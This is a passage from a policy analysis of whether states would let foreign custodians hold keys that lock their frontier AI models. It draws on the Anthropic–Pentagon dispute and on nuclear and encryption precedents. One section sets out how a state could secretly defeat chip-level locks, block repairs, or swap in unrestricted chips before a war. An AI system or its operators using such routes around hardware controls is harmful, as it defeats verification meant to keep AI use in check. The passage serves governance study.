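On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

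Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's models were still "definitely supply chain risks" and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbids weapons development, but RedState lists it among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

### Would the Pentagon's reasoning apply to a foreign custodian?

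The government feared that Anthropic could stop a model in the middle of an operation, which turned out to be impossible. A foreign custodian with a renewable license would have that power under the treaty, so the case against a custodian is stronger than the case against Anthropic on the main factual point.

The home state might also worry about whether it could use the next version of its model. If a treaty required new keys whenever the state updated its model, the custodian would have a new chance to object every few months. The state could test each model thoroughly and still not know whether the custodian would approve the next one.

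A custodian's good character would not help much. Katsas looked at what Anthropic did to the product and set aside its reasons, but a neutral custodian's defense would depend on its reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, on this reading of the law, the government could label an ordinary software company a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A foreign office that could withhold a key seems to fit that description. Congress could exempt a treaty custodian by law, but until it did, the Pentagon might have legal grounds to exclude a model under custody from its systems.

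In other ways a custodian would be less threatening than Anthropic. It could stop the model but could not retrain it or teach it to refuse a task, abilities that the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic. Hegseth also complained of "unelected tech executives", and a custodian would get its authority from a treaty that the American government had chosen to sign. That might not satisfy him, since American voters cannot remove foreign officials, but it would be hard to call an agreement with other governments a company's whim. A treaty would also bind the rival, whereas Anthropic's terms limited the American military without doing so.

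The retaliation finding makes the designation weaker evidence about foreign custody. If Lin is right, the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and a custodian that kept quiet might have had no trouble. The D.C. Circuit instead found that the department had acted because of the contract, and noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The courts' readings of the two procurement laws could differ without contradiction, but their conclusions about the government's motive conflict.

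The contract demand is better evidence than the punishment because it doesn't depend on that argument. On 9 January, seven weeks before the ban, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, including those with companies he had no quarrel with. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that companies may criticize the government but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

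The department may still be more flexible than the clause suggests. After it broke with Anthropic, it agreed to put OpenAI's models on its classified network, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later said he was working with the department on more guardrails around surveillance. The Pentagon might therefore accept some limits from a partner it trusts, but accepting limits it helps write is very different from giving a foreigner a veto.

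### One model for hospitals and armies

A treaty could try to avoid this problem by exempting military use, as the European Union's AI law does. This would be harder with frontier models than with specialized military ones because frontier models are general tools. A hospital that wants to repair a piece of software and an army that wants to break into it could both ask the same model to find a weakness.

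The chip can do little to distinguish military from civilian uses. Aarne and Petrie consider a processor that would lock down if someone used it to fly a military drone. They conclude that the processor would struggle to detect that it was flying a drone, let alone distinguish one dropping packages from one dropping bombs. They suggest that intelligence agencies could identify most military facilities by other means, but some dangerous military uses of AI may not need a recognizable facility.

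Even the Pentagon chose not to sort Claude's uses into safe and unsafe ones. It told the D.C. Circuit that it wanted a clean break instead of a slow and expensive review of every system, and the court accepted this. Its contractors must now do the sorting. They may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, but National Law Review asks whether this covers an accounting or personnel program that supports the contract indirectly. Some contractors may drop Claude to be safe. If an American company has trouble telling permitted uses from prohibited ones for its own government, a custodian abroad would have even more trouble doing so for another country.

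An exemption that let the armed forces keep a readable copy of the weights would also make the lock on the civilian copy nearly useless, and a rival would doubt that the treaty limited anything important. Claude Gov shows that a government can have a separate version for its own use, but if that version had the same general abilities, a rival would have the same doubt.

The treaty could exempt a fixed number of chips instead of a purpose. In the example above, the armed forces could run anything on their 50,000 chips, and nobody would have to ask whether a task was military. The weights would still have to stay encrypted outside those chips. This would protect secrecy and freedom of use better than a rule about purposes. It would also make the limit on wartime expansion obvious, so generals would probably fight hard over the number.

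### When one state secretly breaks the locks

The losses above are what a state would face if the locks worked equally well on everyone. A state would be much worse off if its rival had found a way around them, because it would still need permission to act when its rival did not.

The FlexHEG design could prolong the advantage of a government that has defeated the locks. If every approving government has to sign each update, that government may be able to block the repair by withholding its signature.

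Suppose country A discovers a flaw that lets its chips run without a license. Six months later, country B's engineers find the flaw and propose a software update to close it. Country A refuses to sign the update, saying it may contain a backdoor. Nobody can easily prove that A is lying, since a careful government might raise the same objection in good faith.

If the members extend the old rules while they argue, only B's chips remain restricted. If they let the rules expire, every honest member's chips lock down or revert to stricter limits, while A's keep running without restriction. Expiry normally gives governments a reason to settle, but A would benefit more the longer the dispute lasted. B, now aware of the flaw, could exploit it too. That would restore some balance but destroy the agreement, and A would still have had a six-month head start.

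If a large majority could approve repairs, A could not block one alone. But the same majority could then call a new restriction a repair and impose it on a government that had refused it. Unanimity was attractive because it prevents this loss of control. The best compromise might be a narrower power to fix urgent security flaws, with independent engineers checking that each update does nothing else. This would not work for a flaw in the silicon, which a software update may be unable to fix.

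A repair could also come too late to change much if A had already used the flaw to extract a readable copy of its model. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on training would require compromising many chips, whereas a few might be enough to run a model in forbidden ways.

A state could also obey the rules until a war began and then replace its restricted chips with unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie list this as an unsolved problem for AI chips built into weapons. A rival that had kept to the rules might not discover the swap until the fighting was under way, when it could no longer catch up.

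### What a state would get in return

The military options a state would lose have to be weighed against the value of limiting its rivals. States give up useful weapons in arms control agreements because the limit on a rival may be worth more. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defenses against ballistic missiles. Each gave up protection it might have wanted, partly because the other's defenses could have weakened its own nuclear deterrent.

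The same reasoning can apply to a frontier model. Suppose a state gains 10 points a year from unrestricted military use of its own model and loses 15 from its rival's. Without a treaty, it loses 5 points a year overall. If a treaty removes both uses, it ends up at zero, so it is better off even though it has given up something valuable.

| Invented example | Own use | Harm from rival's use | No treaty | Treaty that both obey | Treaty that the rival secretly breaks |
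|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched state | 10 | 15 | −5 | 0 | −15 |
| Clear leader | 10 | 6 | +4 | 0 | −6 |

The evenly matched state should still worry about cheating. If the rival breaks the treaty with probability p, the state can expect to lose 15p points. It would lose 5 points without a treaty, so it benefits from signing only if p is below one third. Better locks and inspections would therefore make it more willing to accept the same military limits.

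The clear leader has no reason to sign, even if the rival is perfectly honest, because it would give up a gain of 4 points. That could change if it expected to lose its lead. If it stayed ahead for one more year and then became evenly matched, it would gain 4 points in the first year without the treaty and lose 5 in the second. Signing would therefore be slightly better over the two years. An American official who expected China to catch up that soon might find this argument persuasive.

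An official who expected their state's lead in AI to grow would not agree to let outsiders hold keys. Aarne and Petrie explain that advanced AI could help its owner develop even better AI, so a small early lead might become too large for anyone to close. They see this as a reason for limits, since rivals who feared being left behind for good might attack first, but the leader could see it as a reason to hurry. They admit that preserving a balance of power is "a big ask", because the leader usually has to give up its technological advantage or share it.

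They also describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding licenses. They would not expect governments to use it often. It would be meant to give a state that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A leader that accepted the veto would give its rival a new bargaining tool.

States can also limit each other's weapons without handing over the keys to a general model. Drones could carry chips that prove a person must approve each attack, which would fit the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. Aarne and Petrie consider this quite speculative, since someone would first have to turn the promise into a rule a chip could check. The military would give up much less than under custody, because it could still use the general model freely for planning,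 intelligence and everything else.

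## Have states ever let foreigners share control of their weapons or secrets?

States have shared control of their nuclear weapons, but only with allies and usually for only a small part of the arsenal. The best-known attempt to include a rival is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the whole technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused.

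### The American offer of 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to negotiate at the United Nations, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) traces much of it to a study the State Department published that March. The study's scientists and engineers doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants while nations owned them. They wanted an international authority to own and run the plants, so that anyone else caught operating one would obviously be breaking the rules.

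Baruch kept most of this. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that threatened world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world.

This was a much larger transfer of power than outside key custody, which would leave the model and machines with the home state. Even some Americans thought it went too far. Mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership of uranium mines, and one of his advisers said such ownership would violate the rights of private enterprise. In his speech, Baruch proposed giving the authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that allowed national mining to continue under the authority's control.

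The State Department's study did not cover punishment, so Baruch proposed penalties for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He wanted no country to be able to veto these penalties in the UN Security Council. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Giving up the veto was a real change for the United States. American officials had insisted on a veto while negotiating the UN Charter, Wu notes, because they would not let the UN order American forces into action without American consent. But the Soviet Union would have lost far more. The Security Council had 11 members and needed seven votes to act, so five refusals could block a decision. Without its veto, the Soviet Union would have needed four other members to refuse with it, and it could usually count on only one, Poland. The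 United States had enough friends on the Council to feel safe without a veto.

### Why the American bombs came last

Under Baruch's plan, governments would first agree on a system of control, put it into operation and set the punishments. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch said the authority's charter should fix the stages, but American negotiators never specified the conditions under which the United States would dispose of its bombs.

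The order was deliberate. Vannevar Bush, a government science adviser, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so the Soviet Union would be stronger if the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand if someone "doublecrossed them". According to the State Department's study, all the working plants would still be in the United States during the transition, so the Americans would be ahead if the system broke down.

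Truman wrote more bluntly to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The same month, less than four weeks after the talks opened, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. Wu thinks the test and the missing details may well have made the Soviet Union doubt the American promise.

### The Soviet counterproposal

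Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. His three-page text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have outlawed atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, with a system of control to follow. According to a newspaper report of the time, National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each government would have had six months to pass its own laws against violations. Gromyko also argued that the secret of atomic energy could not remain one country's property for long.

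Only the United States had atomic weapons, so only it would have had to destroy any. Nothing guaranteed that a second agreement, on control, would follow, and Wu reports that the Soviet Union acknowledged this. If the talks on control had failed, the United States would have given up its bombs without getting inspectors into the Soviet Union.

A government considering key custody would probably find Gromyko's objections to Baruch's plan familiar. He said that international ownership and management would let the authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. He called the proposed inspections incompatible with sovereignty and rejected any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but not inspectors living in the country, and its proposals included almost nothing on finding hidden plants.

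Soviet documents suggest that some of this movement was for show. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that one of the delegation's scientific advisers complained in October 1946 that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed control altogether. By November, Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had been running a crash program to build his own bomb since August 1945. A government can therefore publicly support "international control" while firmly intending to keep its own weapon.

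On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, where the talks took place, voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

### Could a different order have worked?

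The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order in which the other took the greater risk first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until it could verify that nobody else was building any. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm before foreigners entered Soviet territory or gained power over Soviet industry. A custody treaty could easily produce the same argument. American officials would want inspectors to find China's unregistered chips before a foreign key locked an American model, and Chinese officials would want the American model locked before they opened their data centers.

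Better bargaining might have brought the American and Soviet positions closer. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body take some decisions by majority vote, "in appropriate cases". Wu, drawing on a former State Department official, thinks the Americans could have asked which cases and moved the argument away from the veto. Instead, they stuck to their original position.

Probably no compromise on timing would have been enough. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb and had expected Truman to keep his. This is a recollection, but the crash program supports it. The American offer is harder to judge because the Soviet Union never tested it. According to the same former official, the United States had demobilized so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance would have left it "naked".

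The offer is still evidence against the simplest prediction, which is that leading states will refuse to share control. The United States publicly proposed to give up sole control of its most important weapon, partly because its leaders thought they would lose their monopoly anyway. But American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, and Wu suggests that this made the Americans think they could insist on their own terms. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, three years after Baruch's speech.

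### Britain's lost veto over the American bomb

When Baruch spoke, Britain already had a secret veto over the use of the American bomb. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had signed an agreement in Quebec to work together on atomic energy. They promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan.

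The Quebec Agreement is the strongest precedent for a foreign veto over a leading power's main weapon. It applied to every American bomb, wherever it was. But Britain was a wartime ally that had started its own research early and was sending scientists to the American project. When Roosevelt signed, the bomb did not yet exist, and he did not have to defend the promise to Congress.

Senior senators were appalled when they learned of the veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948 in a new arrangement on uranium supplies and technical information. By then the United States had already cut back its cooperation. When Britain asked for more help in April 1946, Truman replied that the promise of cooperation covered only basic science, not help with building plants.

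After that, Britain had to settle for a say over American bombers on its own soil. The two governments agreed in January 1952 that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for "joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, calls the reference to circumstances an "escape clause". It notes that Washington repeatedly refused to reaffirm a more personal promise Truman had made to Prime Minister Clement Attlee. The United States could argue that a war had left no time to consult, and bombers based elsewhere needed no British consent.

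### Two keys for the Thor missiles

The Thor missiles that the United States sent to Britain from 1958 are the clearest example of shared physical control. They could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. Atomic Archive's *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile* describes them as a stopgap until the Americans had missiles that could reach it from the United States.

Twigg and Scott (2000) explain that the deal helped repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States had forced Britain to abandon an invasion of Egypt. Britain's Air Ministry had doubts about Thor and feared that it would threaten Blue Streak, the missile Britain was developing. Washington first proposed American crews, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, but the British government could not easily defend that at home. In the final deal, Britain set aside £10 million to build the sites,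 the United States paid all the dollar costs, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated the missiles.

Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States transferred missiles to Britain, and the two governments were to decide jointly whether to launch them (treaty text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1958). The United States kept full ownership, custody and control of the warheads, as American law required. An RAF officer held the key needed to launch the missile and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by not using its key.

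The Thor force consisted of 60 missiles in 20 RAF squadrons, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history AF delivers first Thor IRBM*. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews had 59 ready to fire. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads by then, so the British key could block about a quarter of one percent of them. Britain also had its own bombs and bombers, so it did not depend entirely on the American key. When the last Thor squadrons closed in August 1963, both countries still had nuclear forces they could use alone.

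The closest AI equivalent would be a copy of an American frontier model, kept in a British data center, that needed both an American and a British key to run. Britain could stop that copy, but not the copies in Virginia or Texas. Outside key custody would cover those copies too, which would be more like giving Britain a key to the missiles in Nebraska.

### American bombs at allied bases

The United States has stationed nuclear weapons with other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, since the 1950s. It now keeps them in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026). The weapons stay in American custody in peacetime, but NATO policy would allow allied crews to use them in a war with authorization.

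In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO's hands. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. The ally may have the base, the aircraft and the pilot, but it can't use the bomb until the Americans release the code. This is technically close to a model that won't run without a foreign signature, but politically it is the reverse of custody, because the weapon's owner holds the code and uses it to restrain the host.

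Allies also have a say in nuclear policy through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs. Hood points out that lawyers can argue over whether this amounts to "control", since a government that advises against a policy may restrain it without being able to stop it. This difference matters a great deal to a home state considering custody, because it could go ahead with a military use of its model over an ally's objections but not without the ally's key.

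Russia has similarly placed nuclear weapons in Belarus, a close ally, since 2023. President Vladimir Putin justified this by saying that the United States had long done the same. Neither Russia nor the United States has offered the other a say over the weapons it keeps abroad.

### The Multilateral Force

In the early 1960s the United States went further and proposed a nuclear fleet that several NATO countries would own together. The main version of this plan, the Multilateral Force, called for 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew from at least three countries. Mixed crews would have made it hard for any one government to seize a ship and its missiles.

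American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own. Firing the missiles would have required American consent, so the Europeans would have helped pay for a force they could not use alone. Some officials hinted that the United States might give up its veto if Europe united politically, but it never offered to.

The plan failed because few countries wanted it enough. Britain already had nuclear weapons and saw little reason to pay for more ships, France was hostile, and many members of Congress disliked sharing. The Soviet Union objected to any West German role in nuclear weapons. An experiment with a mixed crew on a US Navy destroyer worked reasonably well, but President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964 and the project faded away.

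Even this plan would have left most American missiles under American control. The fleet would have carried 200 missiles, while the United States was building 41 submarines of its own with 16 missiles each, 656 in all. The allies would have had a share in the additional fleet but no veto over the American submarines.

### Why France refused

France rejected both sides of this bargain. President Charles de Gaulle refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons in France unless France controlled them, so in 1959 NATO had to move about 200 American aircraft from French bases to Britain and West Germany. France also refused to let its own deterrent depend on an ally's permission.

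In September 1958, de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States make joint decisions on world security, including the use of nuclear weapons. This would have given France a say over American weapons far from French soil. President Eisenhower turned him down the next month, even though France was an ally. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a foreign government openly asking a leading power for a veto over its main weapon.

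At Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain, which would fit them with its own warheads. Britain would assign the missiles to NATO but could use them alone when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. Kennedy offered similar terms to France, which had tested its first bomb in February 1960. De Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963, along with the Multilateral Force. France did not yet have the submarines or warheads to use the missiles, and de Gaulle doubted that any American president would risk American cities to save European ones.

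Britain and France both feared dependence on the United States. Britain accepted American missiles because this saved a great deal of money and it had a written right to use them alone in an emergency. France paid for its own. A country that can build its own frontier model could make either choice, but even Britain, the more trusting ally, insisted on that right.

### Encryption keys in American hands

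In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip and asked people to accept encryption that the American government could unlock. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a secret method designed by the NSA.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The government would split it into two parts under a 2-of-2 threshold scheme, giving one to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither part alone revealed anything about the key. During a call, the chip sent a small block of data containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both parts of the chip's key, combine them to decrypt the call's key, and listen.

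The system had a flaw that let users encrypt their calls without giving investigators access. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that the receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. There are only 65,536 such codes, so a computer could try false blocks until one passed, leaving investigators with a block they couldn't use.

Foreign customers objected that two American agencies held both parts of the key. American companies warned that they could not sell such products abroad. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved on to "key recovery", in which companies or other approved agents would hold the keys. It offered to relax export limits for companies that promised to build recovery into their products, and it sent an ambassador to persuade other governments.

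The ambassador had little success. In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines that let each government decide whether to demand access to keys. That October, the European Commission publicly expressed doubts about such access. France wanted access to encrypted messages but planned to license the key-holders itself. These governments disagreed about surveillance, but none needed the United States to hold its citizens' keys.

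A case in Sweden showed what they were worried about. To satisfy American export rules, the international version of Lotus Notes, an American program for email and documents, used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA had to guess only the other 40, which made its search about 17 million times easier than anyone else's. In November 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that members of parliament and tax officials were using the program. Lotus had announced the design publicly, so the Swedish users, unlike Crypto AG's customers, could have found out about it, but many apparently never had.

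### The experts' warning about key recovery

In May 1997 Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and eight other cryptographers and computer scientists argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that any system built for government access would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption. Such a system would create a second way to reach the secret, outside the owner's control. A collection of keys would attract thieves and spies, and the staff who handled it could abuse their access or make mistakes.

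They also distinguished between what users and governments wanted. A company might keep a spare key in case an employee lost the original and locked it out of its files. Governments wanted to read messages as well as files, and to do so quickly, at any hour and without the user's knowledge. Working that fast leaves less time to check whether a request is genuine.

Some of these warnings apply less to frontier models. The cryptographers worried about a system with millions of users, thousands of products and many police forces, whereas a custody treaty might cover a few dozen models. But the danger of a concentrated target would be greater, because one key could protect a model worth billions of dollars. A custodian that had to renew licenses daily would also face the same pressure to answer quickly.

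In January 2000 the United States removed most of its limits on exporting encryption, and its campaign for key recovery was effectively over. The episode is good evidence that foreign governments and customers resist letting Washington hold keys to their secrets. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a veto, because key recovery would have let US agencies read messages but not block them.

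### When states agreed to share

The nuclear cases differ mainly in how much of the arsenal the foreigner could block and what the owner received in return.

| Case | What the foreigner could block | What the owner stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–1948 | Any American use of the bomb, by Britain | British scientists and research |
| Baruch Plan, never adopted | All national atomic weapons, through an international authority | Confidence that no rival would build a bomb |
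| Thor, 1958–1963 | 60 missiles in Britain | Launch sites close to the Soviet Union |
| Multilateral Force, never built | 200 missiles at sea | A West Germany content without its own bomb |
| De Gaulle's proposal of 1958, refused | American nuclear weapons anywhere | Closer French cooperation |

Every arrangement that took effect required an alliance, but an alliance was not enough, as Eisenhower's refusal of de Gaulle shows. The owner also had to need something the ally could supply, such as scientists in 1943 or land in 1958. The sharing ended when the owner no longer needed what the ally supplied. Britain lost its veto once the United States could build bombs without British help, and the Thor missiles were returned to the United States once missiles based there could reach the Soviet Union.

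The ally usually depended on the owner too. Britain relied on American protection and was therefore unlikely to use its Thor key to obstruct the United States in a war against the Soviet Union, which made the key easier for Washington to tolerate.

No leading power in these cases accepted a rival's working veto over its main capability. The Quebec Agreement gave a veto to an ally, and the Baruch Plan would have bound the United States only after an international authority had made sure the Soviet Union could not build a bomb. The record is short, and governments rarely made such requests, so it can't prove that a leading AI state would always refuse. But it suggests that China and the United States would find it much easier to give an ally a key to copies of a model on the ally's soil than to give each other a key to the models at home.

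## How did the NPT exempt the nuclear-weapon states from full safeguards?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could join, keep its weapons and refuse inspections. Every other state that joined had to promise never to build a bomb and had to accept safeguards, the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, was far less ambitious than the Baruch Plan of 1946.

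### How the treaty divides its members

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), exempts the nuclear-weapon states through a definition in one article and an omission in another, rather than through an explicit exemption. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had exploded its first bomb in 1964. India tested a device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. It has never joined.

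Changing the date would be very hard because Article VIII requires an amendment to win the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment that would end its special status.

Under Article I of the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state build or acquire them. Under Article II, the other states may not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article I does not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from keeping or enlarging their arsenals.

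The first paragraph of Article III begins "Each non-nuclear-weapon State Party" and requires those states to accept safeguards on all their uranium, plutonium and similar material in all peaceful activities, wherever they carry them out. It does not mention the five nuclear-weapon states. The second paragraph does bind them, because it lets any party supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes only if the material will be under safeguards there. The treaty therefore requires safeguards on American uranium in a Japanese power station but not on the same uranium in Ohio.

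The reasoning for the exemption is in Article III, which limits safeguards to the "exclusive purpose of verification" that a state is keeping its promises under the treaty, to prevent nuclear energy from being diverted from peaceful uses to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states made no promise to keep their own material out of weapons, so an inspector who found American plutonium going into an American bomb would not have found a violation. This is the best reason for the exemption, but it is incomplete, because the five did promise not to help other states get the bomb, and the treaty requires no inspections on their territory to check that promise.

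### What the exempt states owed in return

Article IV recognizes every party's right to use nuclear energy peacefully. Parties with the means to help must also contribute to peaceful nuclear development elsewhere, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. Much of this duty fell on the five nuclear-weapon states because they had much of the world's nuclear expertise in 1968. Article V promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs. Governments later abandoned the idea.

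The nuclear-weapon states' larger obligation was disarmament. Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but only these five states had arsenals to negotiate away.

This bargain sets stricter terms for the non-nuclear-weapon states. Those that joined at the start had to begin negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Article VI has no deadline, sets no number of weapons to destroy and assigns no inspectors to check progress. A non-nuclear-weapon state can violate its obligations by hiding a few kilograms of plutonium, but it is hard to say when a nuclear-weapon state has violated Article VI.

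The non-nuclear-weapon states could once have used this against the five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed time or indefinitely. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Each state can still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the parties no longer have a set date when they can make renewal conditional on more disarmament.

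### The fear of losing trade secrets

The strongest resistance to the exemption in 1967 came from countries close to the United States. Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons, including West Germany, opposed the plan to inspect only states like themselves. Their objection was largely commercial, according to a State Department history published with the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. They expected inspections to interrupt plant operations, and they worried that inspectors with access to buildings and records would learn industrial secrets. A West German company selling reactors would face both problems when competing with an American company that was exempt from inspection.

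Several states that refused to join objected more broadly to the arrangement, calling it "blatantly discriminatory" and offensive to their idea of sovereignty, according to the National Academies' 1980s study *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

Diplomats tried to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty and failed. By late 1967 the dispute was a serious obstacle to getting the big industrial countries to sign. On 2 December President Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain announced a similar offer two days later. The State Department history credits the two offers with helping to win over key industrial countries,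 and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance.

The offers did not change the treaty's text, so the five nuclear-weapon states still had no duty to accept inspection, though two had volunteered for some. Johnson was also responding to the complaint about competition rather than the one about weapons. According to its preamble, the later American agreement was meant to show other states that safeguards would not put them at a "commercial disadvantage". Inspections of American reactors would share the burden of safeguards, but they would not reveal how many bombs the United States was making.

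### How the American offer worked in practice

The first problem with inspecting the nuclear-weapon states was cost. Nearly 50 governments met in an IAEA committee from 1970 to 1971 to work out the new safeguards agreements, and they recognized that the United States and Britain together had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting all the American and British facilities would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, with no prospect of catching a treaty violation.

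Australia suggested a cheaper way to achieve the same purpose. The IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and do less at the rest. The idea made sense as a response to the complaint that competitors escaped inspection, and Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed it.

The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA in November 1977, and it took effect on 9 December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's speech. The United States alone decides which facilities to list as eligible for safeguards, and the IAEA alone decides which listed facilities to inspect, provided it treats American companies in similar positions fairly. At the chosen facilities, inspectors follow the same procedures they use at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states.

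The agreement also protects against the kind of spying Japan and West Germany had feared. The IAEA must guard commercial secrets and ask only for the information it needs. If the United States considers a design especially sensitive, it can require inspectors to study the papers on American premises rather than at IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

The United States can also end an inspection without breaking the agreement. It may remove a facility from the list "as it deems appropriate", and it may move nuclear material from a listed facility to any other place, including one that inspectors cannot enter. Inspectors verify that material is withdrawn only as the agreement allows, and it allows the United States to make these withdrawals. A non-nuclear-weapon state with a full safeguards agreement can't remove its material from inspection and use it for a bomb without breaking the treaty.

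The first American list had more than 200 facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA chose three of them for full safeguards: two commercial reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. Until 1988 it generally switched to a different set of three about every two years. A protocol to the agreement also let the IAEA request records and design information from other facilities without routinely inspecting them. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, under either the agreement or the protocol.

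The United States also opened at least one facility that it might easily have kept closed. From 1983 to 1985, inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of a new uranium enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. Enrichment increases the share of the kind of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at higher levels, in bombs, so both competitors and weapon designers would have been interested in the centrifuges. The inspections ended when the Department of Energy canceled the project.

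### The five voluntary offers compared

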